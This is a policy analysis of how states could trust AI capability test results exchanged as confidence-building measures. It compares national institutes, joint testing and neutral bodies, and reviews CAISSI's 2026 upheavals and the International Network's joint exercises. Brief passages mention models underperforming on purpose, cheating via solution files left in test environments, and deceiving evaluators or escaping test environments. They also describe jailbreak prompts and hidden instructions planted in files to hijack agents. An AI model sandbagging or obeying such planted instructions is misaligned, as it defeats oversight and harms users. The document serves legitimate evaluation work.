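# Who should test AI systems for declarations between states: national institutes, joint teams or a neutral body

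## What would states declare about AI, and why does it matter who ran the test?

A confidence-building measure is a planned procedure by which governments try to prevent hostilities and build trust in one another, often by sharing information they would otherwise have to guess at. Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, dates the term's entry into diplomacy to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed, on a voluntary basis, to give notice of major military activities and let others observe them. The practice is somewhat older, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963. It later became stricter, and in the Vienna Document of 1990 European states accepted on-site inspections and yearly exchanges of military information.

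Governments that worry about each other's artificial intelligence could exchange declarations about it. One government (the declaring state) would tell another (the receiving state) what its most capable AI systems can do, and would back the statement with test results. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention already exchange forms about their laboratories, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants, with problems that AI declarations could share. Puscas finds that states' submissions have been scant and inconsistent, mostly because states lack the will. She adds that a form can be wrong without being dishonest, since officials run short of time and agencies fail to coordinate.

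No regime for declaring AI test results appears to be in force as of December 2026. The closest match is a proposal in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI. Under this proposal, rival states would tell each other where their major data centres are and give updates on the capabilities of their internal systems. Puscas lists voluntary publication of good testing practice as a possible measure, but this falls well short of publishing results. The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that American officials likewise expected to exchange testing methods with China.

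The case for going further is that test results bear directly on what a rival fears. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that evaluations of another country's systems could slow a race by showing that everyone is keeping an agreement to move slowly. They also consider evaluations a more direct measure of progress than the amount of computing power used in training. These arguments assume that the receiving state believes the results.

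### Two successes in ten runs

In a hypothetical case, state A declares to state B that its leading model completed a simulated network attack in 2 of 10 runs. The simulation uses a closed set of computers that stands in for a company's network, and the model has to break in, move from machine to machine and copy a protected file. B's officials must decide how to interpret the declaration.

A 20% success rate from ten runs is an imprecise estimate. The 95% confidence interval stretches from about 3% to about 56%, so the model might almost never succeed, or it might succeed more than half the time. A could narrow the interval with more runs, but no number of runs would show B whether A tested its best model or how hard the testers tried.

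A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology, rather than what it usually does. Elicitation is the tester's effort to bring out the model's full ability through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or more computing power. A model that fails with a careless prompt may succeed with a good one, so a score always depends on both the model and the tester.

### Seven steps, and what can happen at each

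An evaluation can be split into seven steps: choosing the model version, obtaining access to it, choosing the test materials (the tasks, answer keys, simulated networks and scoring rules), eliciting the model's capabilities, running the test, scoring it and reporting the results. Much of what follows draws on *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governmental members that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The guide covers automatically graded tests. It leaves tests of agents, such as A's simulated attack, largely to other documents, though it suggests that many of the same practices apply. It doesn't measure how much each choice changes a score, so the sizes below are illustrations.

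A developer may hold several versions of a model at once: one for the public, another about to replace it, and a stronger one that only its own staff use. State A could test the public version and truthfully describe it as the leading model on the market, while leaving out the stronger internal one. The tested model may also differ from the released one without any intent to mislead. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that developers often modify a model after giving it to outside testers and before releasing it.

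The testers' access to the model matters almost as much. Developers add safeguards that make a model refuse requests for help with hacking, and if A's testers leave these on, some runs will fail because the model refused, not because it lacked the ability. The International Network also warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on which company serves it, for instance because one provider stores its parameters at lower numerical precision to save money.

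The test materials also affect the result. A model will succeed less often against a simulated network full of unusual software than against one built from common products with well-known flaws, though each is a fair test of some ability. Contamination instead overstates a model's ability, because a model that has seen the tasks or their answers in training scores higher than it would on new ones.

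Testers probably have the most discretion in elicitation. A's staff could spend an afternoon or three months on prompts, and in good faith call either a reasonable effort. The International Network advises evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded, and to tune on tasks separate from those used for the final score, since tuning on the final tasks inflates it. Such a record would help B, but it could not rule out a better method that nobody tried. Scher and Thiergart think proof of sufficient elicitation may be impossible for advanced enough systems, partly because a developer, or the model itself, might underperform on purpose. An honest result can also go out of date. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) allows for the possibility that new prompting methods will make an old model perform much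 better on a critical measure.

If A runs the test, it can choose which results to declare. Suppose the model's true success rate is 40%. A batch of ten independent runs then has about a 17% chance of producing two successes or fewer. If A runs five batches, it has about a 60% chance of getting at least one that low, and it can declare that batch without altering any of the data.

The score depends on what counts as completing the attack. If the model took control of the target machine in five of the eight failed runs but did not manage to copy the file, a scorer who counts control of the machine as completion would record 7 of 10.

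Even the form of the report makes a difference. Evaluators often use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If *p* is 20%, the chance of at least one success is about 67% in five attempts and about 89% in ten. So "succeeds one time in five" and "succeeds nine times in ten, given ten tries" describe the same model. Which description matters to B depends on whether an attacker could fail nine times without the defenders noticing.

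At each of these points, a state that wants to reassure its rival would favour low figures, while a state that wants to deter might favour high ones. The state that wants to deter could, for example, be slow to notice that the model had found a solution file left in the test environment, which the International Network lists as a common form of cheating. B cannot tell from "2 of 10" whether A favoured low figures, high figures or neither.

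### Three ways to share out the steps

The usual candidate to run the test is a national institute, a government office that tests advanced AI. Britain and the United States founded the first two in 2023 as AI safety institutes. They are now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISSI, a centre in the US Commerce Department that was until recently called CAISI. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, 11 jurisdictions have followed the model, including the European Union, India and Singapore. Members of the International Network have run some joint exercises.

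In the simplest arrangement, A's institute tests A's model and A's government passes on the result. Under joint testing, institutes from two or more states plan, run or score the same evaluation together. The third option is a neutral body, an international organisation that answers to its member states collectively and employs or directs the testers. The table shows who would control each step if A made a declaration to B.

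| Step | National institute | Joint testing | Neutral body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the model version | A, with the developer | A and B agree; the developer supplies it | The body, under rules its members accept; the developer supplies it |
| Obtain access | A's institute | The joint team, on terms that A, B and the developer accept | The body, through A and the developer |
| Choose the test materials | A's institute | A and B | The body |
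| Elicit | A's institute | The joint team | The body's testers |
| Run | A's institute | The joint team | The body's testers |
| Score | A's institute | A and B, by rules agreed beforehand | The body |
| Report | A's government | A and B | The body, to its members |

Actual arrangements could mix these types. Two institutes could choose the tasks together and leave A to run them alone. That would count as joint testing, but B would have no part in elicitation, where it may most need one. A neutral body may also show B less than a joint team would. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a technical body reviews the models, and officials of the member states may learn which tests it ran and receive a summary. Its director-general may release details if that seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. B would therefore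 have to trust the body's judgement as well as its honesty.

### The company in the room

The developer appears in all three columns because the model usually belongs to a private company. Every arrangement therefore has at least three parties (A, B and the developer), and a neutral body makes four. A's government may be able to declare only what the company lets its institute find out. CAISSI's testing arrangements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI are voluntary, as is the framework for government testing that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

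Companies have their own interests in the result. A low hacking score might spare a developer some restrictions, and a high one might impress customers, while a visit from a rival state's testers puts the developer's trade secrets at risk. Scher and Thiergart expect that trustworthy outside evaluation will almost certainly require developers to take part, but may not require them to be honest if technical checks can confirm which model the testers received. When they wrote, outside evaluators relied almost entirely on trusting developers not to work against them.

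Companies are also beginning to pay for their own testing. Six American firms agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A could use an auditor's findings in its declaration, but B would then be relying on a tester whom the developer had chosen and paid.

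### What an arrangement has to get right

The arrangements differ on four criteria: trust, access, secrecy and staff. Trust means that B has a reason to believe the result other than A's word. In 2013, a United Nations expert group on outer space proposed a checklist for states to apply to any confidence-building measure, which Puscas reproduces as a general guide. One item is to settle who can confirm that a state has carried out the measure. In the example, only A can confirm A's figure if A's institute controls all seven steps.

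Access means that the tester can get the right model from its owner, with the safeguards off and enough computing time to elicit its capabilities properly.

Secrecy complicates both of these, because B's confidence grows with what it sees, but some of the material is dangerous to show. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive datasets on weapons and hacking, as UK AISI reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Publishing these datasets could help people misuse them and could contaminate later tests. The danger is greater between rivals, because evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve national security information that could leak through cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*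 (2025) counts such leaks among the risks of working together.

Staff covers the people who can do the work, along with the money and facilities they need. Puscas gives a lack of trained personnel as one reason for the gaps in the biological declarations. Filling in a form about a laboratory is much easier than finding out what a model can do.

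## Can a state believe results from the other side's own institute?

If A's own institute runs the test, people who already know the models can start work at once. CAISI, the American centre, is small, but many people think it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models pursue the aims people intend. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, says that CAISI's relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic go back to the Biden administration. A foreign team or a new international body would have to build such relationships from nothing.

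A's government also has powers over A's companies that outsiders lack. CAISI itself has few powers, and Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to it. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which used export controls in 2026 to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that Anthropic had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. On its face, a restriction like that would shut out B's testers and most of a neutral body's, while A's institute could keep testing.

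Secrets are also easier to protect, because A's institute can test for weapons knowledge while keeping the sensitive material and the developer's model in the country.

B has trouble trusting A's institute because the institute answers to the government whose declaration it supports. That government could order a false report. It could also influence the results less directly, by appointing a director who won't look for problems or by withholding an awkward result until a later version of the model gives a better one.

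### How much doubt does a good result remove?

Suppose, using invented figures, that A and B have agreed to set the danger level at success in half of all runs of the simulated network attack. Before any test, B thinks it 40% likely that A's model exceeds this level. A then reports that the model is below it. How far B's doubt should fall depends on how often the same tester would report "below" for a model that was above the level.

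Let *P* be B's initial probability that the model is above the level. Let *m* be the miss rate, the share of models truly above the level that the tester nevertheless reports as below. Let *c* be the share of models truly below the level that the tester correctly reports as below. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives B's remaining doubt after a "below" report:

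doubt = P × m / (P × m + (1 − P) × c)

Assume that *c* is 95% for every tester, so each raises a false alarm about one in twenty models that are below the level. Imagine 1,000 cases like this one, with the model above the level in 400 and below it in 600. The tester correctly reports "below" in 570 of the 600. With a miss rate of 10%, it also reports "below" in 40 of the 400 cases where the model is above the level. B therefore sees 610 "below" reports, of which 40 are wrong, and its doubt falls from 40% to 6.6%. The table shows the same calculation for other testers.

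| Tester | Miss rate | Wrong "below" reports, out of all "below" reports | B's remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled tester with full access, whom B trusts | 10% | 40 of 610 | 6.6% |
| Joint team | 20% | 80 of 650 | 12.3% |
| Neutral tester with thin access | 40% | 160 of 730 | 21.9% |
| A's institute, which B suspects of protecting A | 50% | 200 of 770 | 26.0% |

The neutral tester in the third row has no reason to favour A, but its report leaves B only about four percentage points better off than a report from the institute B suspects. The developer may have given it a version with the safeguards on, or a week for testing that needed two months. An honest tester without proper access will miss a lot, so its independence gains B little.

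The first row could describe a neutral body with excellent access, but it could equally describe A's own institute, provided B trusted it. The suspected institute's 50% combines two failings. It might fail to find a dangerous capability, or it might find one and report "below" regardless. If *e* is the share of dangerous models that it honestly misses, and *s* is the chance that it conceals a danger it has found, then

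m = e + (1 − e) × s

With *e* at 10%, a miss rate of 50% means that B puts the chance of concealment at about 44%. (Concealment would also turn some false alarms into "below" reports, but allowing for this only lowers B's doubt from 26.0% to 25.5%.) By the same formula, a report from A's own institute is worth more to B than the joint team's if B puts the chance of concealment below about 11%, and worth more than the neutral tester's if B puts it below about 33%.

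A close ally of A might well settle on a figure under 11%, but a rival probably would not. With a figure that low, the ally would lose something by insisting on a joint test with poorer access. The same institute could therefore satisfy one receiving state but not another.

B's starting belief matters too. If B begins 70% sure that the model is dangerous, a "below" report from the suspected institute leaves B 55% sure, and one from the trusted tester still leaves B about 20% sure. B may also limit how much doubt it will accept. If that limit is 10% and B starts from 40%, it needs a tester with a miss rate under about 16%, which on these figures rules out both the joint team and the neutral one.

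Having A's institute repeat the test would not help B much. A second test might find a capability that the first missed by honest mistake, but an institute willing to conceal a result once would presumably do so again. On the figures above, a second "below" result would reduce B's doubt by only a point or two.

A dangerous result is easier to believe than a reassuring one. If the suspected institute reported "above", B's estimate would rise from 40% to about 87%, close to the 92% that would follow from the trusted tester's report. A state that wants to reassure its rival, not deter it, has no obvious motive to invent a dangerous result. An institute can therefore earn trust by regularly publishing unflattering findings about its own country's models. If B can confirm some of them on models that anyone can download or buy access to, it has grounds for lowering its estimate of concealment.

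### The American centre, April to November 2026

Whether B can believe the results therefore depends largely on what it can observe about the institute's freedom to report bad news. An outside government can learn a lot about this from CAISSI's recent history. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISSI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and according to Hindustan Times some officials felt the decision stemmed from the administration's feud with that company.

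Chris Fall, who had held posts at the Department of Energy and in the White House science office, took over. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for security tests before releasing them. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department gave no explanation at the time. People familiar with the matter later told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI testing.

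In June, shortly after President Trump signed that order, officials told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. Hindustan Times names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. He had pushed for evaluations to give more weight to security, and some in the administration took the halt as a sign that he and his allies wanted more say over the tests. CAISSI kept evaluating models internally. A national-security memorandum that the White House published at about the same time mentioned security officials but not CAISSI in its section on AI threats.

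Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed his departure, but SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* gives no reason for it. Arvind Raman became acting director of CAISSI. He also directs its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped.

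Then, on 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. A Commerce Department official said that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had himself invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage CAISSI.

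On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a looser arrangement. Two unnamed former government officials said CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same change at different stages. The centre still had no permanent director and had not resumed publication about five months after the halt.

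Anyone can see that CAISSI lost two directors and that its assessments stopped appearing, but the claims about motives and the reporting line to the White House come mostly from anonymous sources. None of these reports shows that anyone changed a test result, though critics told the Associated Press they feared the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry.

There is also a legitimate reason for the halt in publication. Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and a detailed public account of what such a model does well might help an attacker. A could also declare its results without publishing them, by sending B the figures in confidence. But the halt still puts B at a disadvantage, because public assessments let outsiders compare CAISSI's findings with their own. B would have to take a confidential result from an institute with no recent public record more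 or less on faith.

The test procedure is also hard to see. By early August the administration had drawn up the voluntary testing framework that the executive order called for, but it had not said publicly what the framework contained or which companies had seen it. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. To find out how the tests work, a rival government would need the United States to disclose more than it has disclosed to its own citizens.

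B can reasonably conclude that the White House can replace the centre's director within days and stop its public reports, and that it has done both. B would be wrong to infer from this that CAISSI falsifies results. It is still a reason to raise *s* in the formula, though no one outside the government can say by how much.

### Would a tester closer to the president be a better one?

Some people welcome the move towards the White House, arguing that it could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money, ABC News reports. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

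The events around Mythos and Fable support this argument better than its advocates' own statements do. CAISSI appears to have tested the model itself days before the government blocked it, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its technical abilities. But Transformer found that these evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a contest among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders with influence over the president. A declaration between states would suffer in the same way if A's institute found that a model was above the danger level and the people who wrote the declaration ignored the finding, as they might.

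A tester with the president's backing could probably also get more cooperation from the companies. A developer that hesitates to give its strongest internal model to a small office in NIST may respond faster to a request from the White House.

For B, though, this can lower one part of the miss rate while raising the other. Suppose an institute at a distance from the president honestly misses 25% of dangerous models because companies give it limited access, and B puts the chance of concealment at 10%. The overall miss rate is then 32.5%. If the institute moves into the White House, better access might cut the honest misses to 10%. But if B's estimate of concealment rises to 30%, the overall miss rate becomes 37%, and B is slightly worse off despite the better test. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show that an institute can lose credibility with B as it gains influence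 within A's government.

A statute might help with both. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House Science Committee in June 2026, would write CAISSI's responsibilities into law. Transformer argues that this would help protect the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISSI should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth, which could conflict with a safety finding that delays a product.

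B would look at these options differently from Congress. The Department of Energy has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so a centre there might run better tests. But many foreign governments would see a declaration from the Department of War about how dangerous American models are as a statement by an interested party. B would probably value most the protections that make interference visible, such as a fixed term for the director and a date by which results must go to both governments. If such rules lowered B's estimate of concealment from 44% to 20%, its doubt after a "below" report would fall from 26% to about 16%.

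### Britain's record comes from other countries' models

UK AISI is formally no more independent of its government than CAISSI, although it has released findings more steadily. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

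Like CAISSI, UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers. Transformer nevertheless judges that it has more influence across government, because its work feeds into regulation and is used by other agencies. Transformer also compared the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. Both developers list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none from CAISSI. So an institute close to the head of government can still produce critical findings that a developer is willing to publish.

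However, OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so when UK AISI finds a flaw in one of their models, the finding does not undermine anything the British government has told a rival about British AI. UK AISI's record is good evidence of skill, and so of a low *e*, but much weaker evidence of what the institute would do if Britain had declared a British model safe and the test came out badly.

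The same caution applies to CAISSI's work on foreign models, which is one of its responsibilities. An American finding that a Chinese model is weak or unsafe may be accurate, but it does not show Beijing how CAISSI handles inconvenient results about American models. To judge that, Beijing would want to see unflattering assessments of American models, which are among the reports CAISSI no longer publishes.

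### Who would test for China?

If the declaring state were China, B would first have to find out who ran the tests. China has the China AI Safety and Development Association, which resembles the Western institutes in name, and state laboratories that work on AI. It is unclear which of them, if any, would run the tests behind a Chinese declaration. Regulators carry out the binding checks on Chinese models, under rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public.

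Poe Zhao, an analyst who founded the publication Hello China Tech, explained those rules to The Indian Express in September 2026. Before launching a service to the public in mainland China, a company may have to file it with the authorities and pass a security assessment. Regulators may inspect the training data, how people labelled it and the algorithms. After launch, the company's duties include controlling content, protecting users and labelling AI-generated material.

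On paper these powers are stronger than those of CAISI or UK AISI, which both depend on cooperation from developers, but they serve a different purpose. Checking whether a chatbot produces forbidden content, or whether its maker labelled the training data properly, does not show an official how often the model can break into a network. A filing could therefore satisfy every Chinese rule and still leave B's main question unanswered.

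The rules are also poorly timed for a declaration because they apply when a company provides a service to the public. A stronger model that a developer uses only internally may not trigger them. Zhao adds that simply releasing a model's parameters for download may not clearly count as providing a service. Regulators can examine how a company trained a public model, but B would be at least as interested in a model the company has not yet released.

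A newer Chinese document comes closer to the dangers that worry foreign governments. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by Technical Committee 260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The committee asks developers to validate safety themselves during training. Zhao stresses that the framework is guidance. It gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to follow a model through training.

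The United States has no such right in law either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with continuing access to training, but this is not American regulation. The United States and China would therefore face similar problems if they exchanged declarations now. American officials would receive results from a regulator with wide legal powers but little public record of measuring dangerous capabilities. Chinese officials would have to rely on a capable tester whose reports have stopped and whose senior staff may soon be working for the White House.

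### How far do governments accept each other's security certificates?

Governments have faced a version of this problem with ordinary software. A state that buys a firewall or an encrypted drive wants to know that it is secure, but retesting every product in every country would be slow and expensive. The Common Criteria are shared standards for such tests. A developer hires an accredited laboratory to examine its product, and a national body certifies the result. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, member states accept one another's certificates. The arrangement had grown to 36 participants by August 2025, according to its news page, *News and Events*.

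The members accept each other's results only up to a certain depth of examination. The Common Criteria grade this depth on a scale of Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) from 1 to 7. Under the 2000 version of the arrangement, members recognised each other's work up to EAL 4. The version that replaced it in September 2014 lowered the general limit to EAL 2. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page by Germany's federal office for information security, explains that if a laboratory abroad has examined a product more deeply, the other members recognise the result only up to the limit. A product with an EAL 5 certificate at home might therefore count as EAL 2 elsewhere.

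Members accept deeper national testing when they have agreed beforehand on what the tester must do. States and companies can work out a detailed common specification for a type of product, known as a collaborative Protection Profile, through an international technical community. A certificate that follows such a profile can gain recognition for testing activities up to EAL 4, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*.

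A and B could copy this structure. They would write a common specification for a test such as the simulated network attack, covering the tasks, settings, number of runs and definition of success. Each institute would then test its own country's models, and each government would recognise the other's results up to an agreed depth of testing. B might accept that a named model succeeded in 2 of 10 runs under the agreed settings without having to accept that nobody could get better results from the model, or that A had no stronger one.

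A common specification would remove some of the freedom that makes a national result hard to interpret. A's institute could no longer pick easy or unusual tasks, or decide after the test what counted as success. It could still choose a weak version of the model and put little effort into elicitation, and B would not be able to watch either step.

The arrangement's members have also had to deal with results that go out of date. In 2017 they decided that a recognised certificate would stay on the main list for five years before moving to an archive. AI test results would need to expire much sooner, because a new prompting method can make them obsolete.

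Its membership gives some hope for recognition across political divides. India and Pakistan have both signed, and India is among the countries whose bodies issue certificates, so on paper Pakistan recognises Indian certificates. But *Who recognizes CC certificates?*, a page by the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF), lists neither China nor Russia as a signatory. The arrangement has therefore never had to support trust between the United States and China, and its low limit may partly explain why the rivals who did join accept it.

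States can also take part without testing anything themselves. Britain still recognises other members' certificates, though it stopped issuing its own in 2019 after its National Cyber Security Centre concluded that a national scheme was no longer a good use of its resources. Similarly, a state with no AI institute could receive declarations under a common scheme without making any.

Even full members keep their own judgement. Canada recognises foreign certificates, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page advises buyers to consider the vendor's reputation and the product's country of origin as well as the certificate when judging risk. A buyer who is still uneasy can choose another product, but B has no such choice about a model that A already has. B would therefore have reason to set its limit even lower, or to ask to be present when A's institute runs the test.

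## What have joint tests by national institutes shown so far?

If B asks to be present when A's institute runs the test, it can cite a few precedents, all among friendly governments. Most come from the International Network. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the Network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The Network has published three joint exercises since its founding in November 2024, and the United States joined only the pilot.

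| Exercise | Members taking part | Who ran the models | Models | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, UK and Singapore, with input from others | Each of the three | Llama 3.1 405B | Public questions testing maths, reading and languages |
| Language exercise, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and UK (leaders), Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Singapore, with repeat runs by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages |
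| Agent exercise, July 2025: fraud and leaks | Singapore (leader), Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
| Agent exercise, July 2025: hacking | UK (leader), EU, Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea | UK, EU and Australia | Two unnamed open-weight models | 119 hacking puzzles |

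### Three institutes, one model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot over October and November 2024, and their technical experts met every week. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Anyone may download the parameters of such a model, so no company had to grant the testers access. The tests were public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the group was then called, acknowledged that two of these benchmarks were probably too easy to tell strong models apart. But easy benchmarks were enough for the members' purpose, which was to learn about running a test together.

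One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. The United States measured 96.4% correct answers, Britain 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%, so the error rate Singapore measured was nearly three times the American one.

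The teams exchanged their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long a response it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The stated ranges of the British and American scores still did not quite overlap, possibly because Britain had used different worked examples.

Singapore might never have found the fault alone, because a score of 89.9% does not look wrong until another institute gets 96%. This is an advantage of having several institutes run the same test, but it depends on their scores differing. If all three had made the same mistake, their scores would have agreed and they would probably have stopped looking.

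The three teams got different scores on SQuAD 2.0, a reading benchmark, and debugging could not close the gap. Some of the benchmark's questions have no answer in the accompanying text, which shows whether a model will make one up. The American team spent extra time on its prompts, gave detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning. It scored 82.7 on a scale that combines two kinds of accuracy. Singapore and Britain both gave basic instructions. Singapore included four worked examples and scored 77.5, while Britain included none and scored 73.3.

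The institutes had put different amounts of effort into elicitation. None had made an error, and each could defend its choice. If A and B had set a danger level of 80 on a test like this, the American team would have reported the model as above it and the other two as below. The Network's remedy was to report the spread of scores across different prompting strategies. B would receive a range from about 73 to 83, which is less tidy but more informative than a single figure.

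The pilot also gives B a rough idea of how far honest testers can disagree. Three friendly institutes testing the same model on the same public questions differed by 6.5 percentage points because of a fault and by 9.4 points because of legitimate choices. B should therefore not treat an eight-point difference between its institute's result and A's as proof of cheating. But A could also distort a result by several points and pass it off as an ordinary difference in method.

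Only the Americans ran the remaining benchmark, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but all the worked examples were in English. In the discussion afterwards, members suggested that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

### In the language exercise, Singapore ran nearly everything

The next exercise followed that suggestion. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members checked whether models' safeguards hold outside English. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Some prompts asked for help with violent or non-violent crime, breaches of privacy or copyright violations. Others were jailbreaks, which are written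 to get a model to ignore its rules, and some were harmless requests.

Singapore set the test conditions, ran both models in all ten languages and wrote the marking guide. Japan repeated the test in Japanese and Australia in Mandarin, using the same settings but slightly different computing set-ups. The other institutes mostly translated prompts and marked responses, and several needed outside help to do so. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) credits researchers from five organisations, including a university institute and an arm of the national science agency.

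This is a sensible way for partners to divide the work. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* concludes that a shared set-up makes joint testing more efficient and effective. For A and B, a single set-up would make scores agree more easily, but it could hide a mistake that everyone shares, and everyone would have to trust whoever runs it. Separate set-ups exposed the fault in the pilot. Repeat runs like Japan's and Australia's are a reasonable compromise, since they cost much less than having every member test everything.

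### Who decides that a response is dangerous?

A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people at the institutes then checked its verdicts. Where they disagreed with the model, the human verdict counted. One of the tested models gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time on average across the languages, and the other 73.7%. The judge model and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. Japanese had the highest rate of disagreement, at 18.9%.

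In Japan's tests, the judge model was more lenient than the human annotators. The annotators marked 400 responses from one of the models and found 81 unacceptable, of which the judge model had passed 40. For the other model, it had passed 19 of the 30 they found unacceptable. It never rejected a response that the humans accepted. If the humans were right, the judge model missed about half to two-thirds of the unacceptable responses. That is about the same miss rate as the institute that B suspected of protecting A, though nobody here was concealing anything. Automatic marking would save A and B a great deal of work, but they would have to check it against human marking before relying on a reassuring result.

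The human judgments were not fully reliable either. Japan's annotators could see which model had written a response and what the judge model had decided, which may have influenced them. South Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds on rereading a response. In one case, a French-language annotator thought an answer about disabling copyright protection was detailed enough to act on, while an English-language annotator who read a similar answer did not.

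National law also affected the testing. The Canadian institute marked the Cantonese responses with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. It found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not work as a test of copyright violation, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

These differences matter less than they seem to. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote. For A's simulated network attack, the marking could be fairly mechanical once A and B had agreed on what counted as success. They would be much more likely to disagree over a test of weapons advice, where someone has to decide how much detail is enough to help an attacker. A and B would probably need to mark sample answers together before seeing any real ones.

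### What can go wrong when a model acts for itself

The agent exercise came closer to the kind of test a declaration would need. An agent is a model that plans its own steps and uses tools, for instance to send email or run code. The Network published the findings in July 2025, when it met in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

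One part dealt with fraud and leaks of private information. Some tasks were explicit requests to do something harmful. Others were innocent requests, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A few were merely careless requests, such as one to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya contributed ten new ones on fraud.

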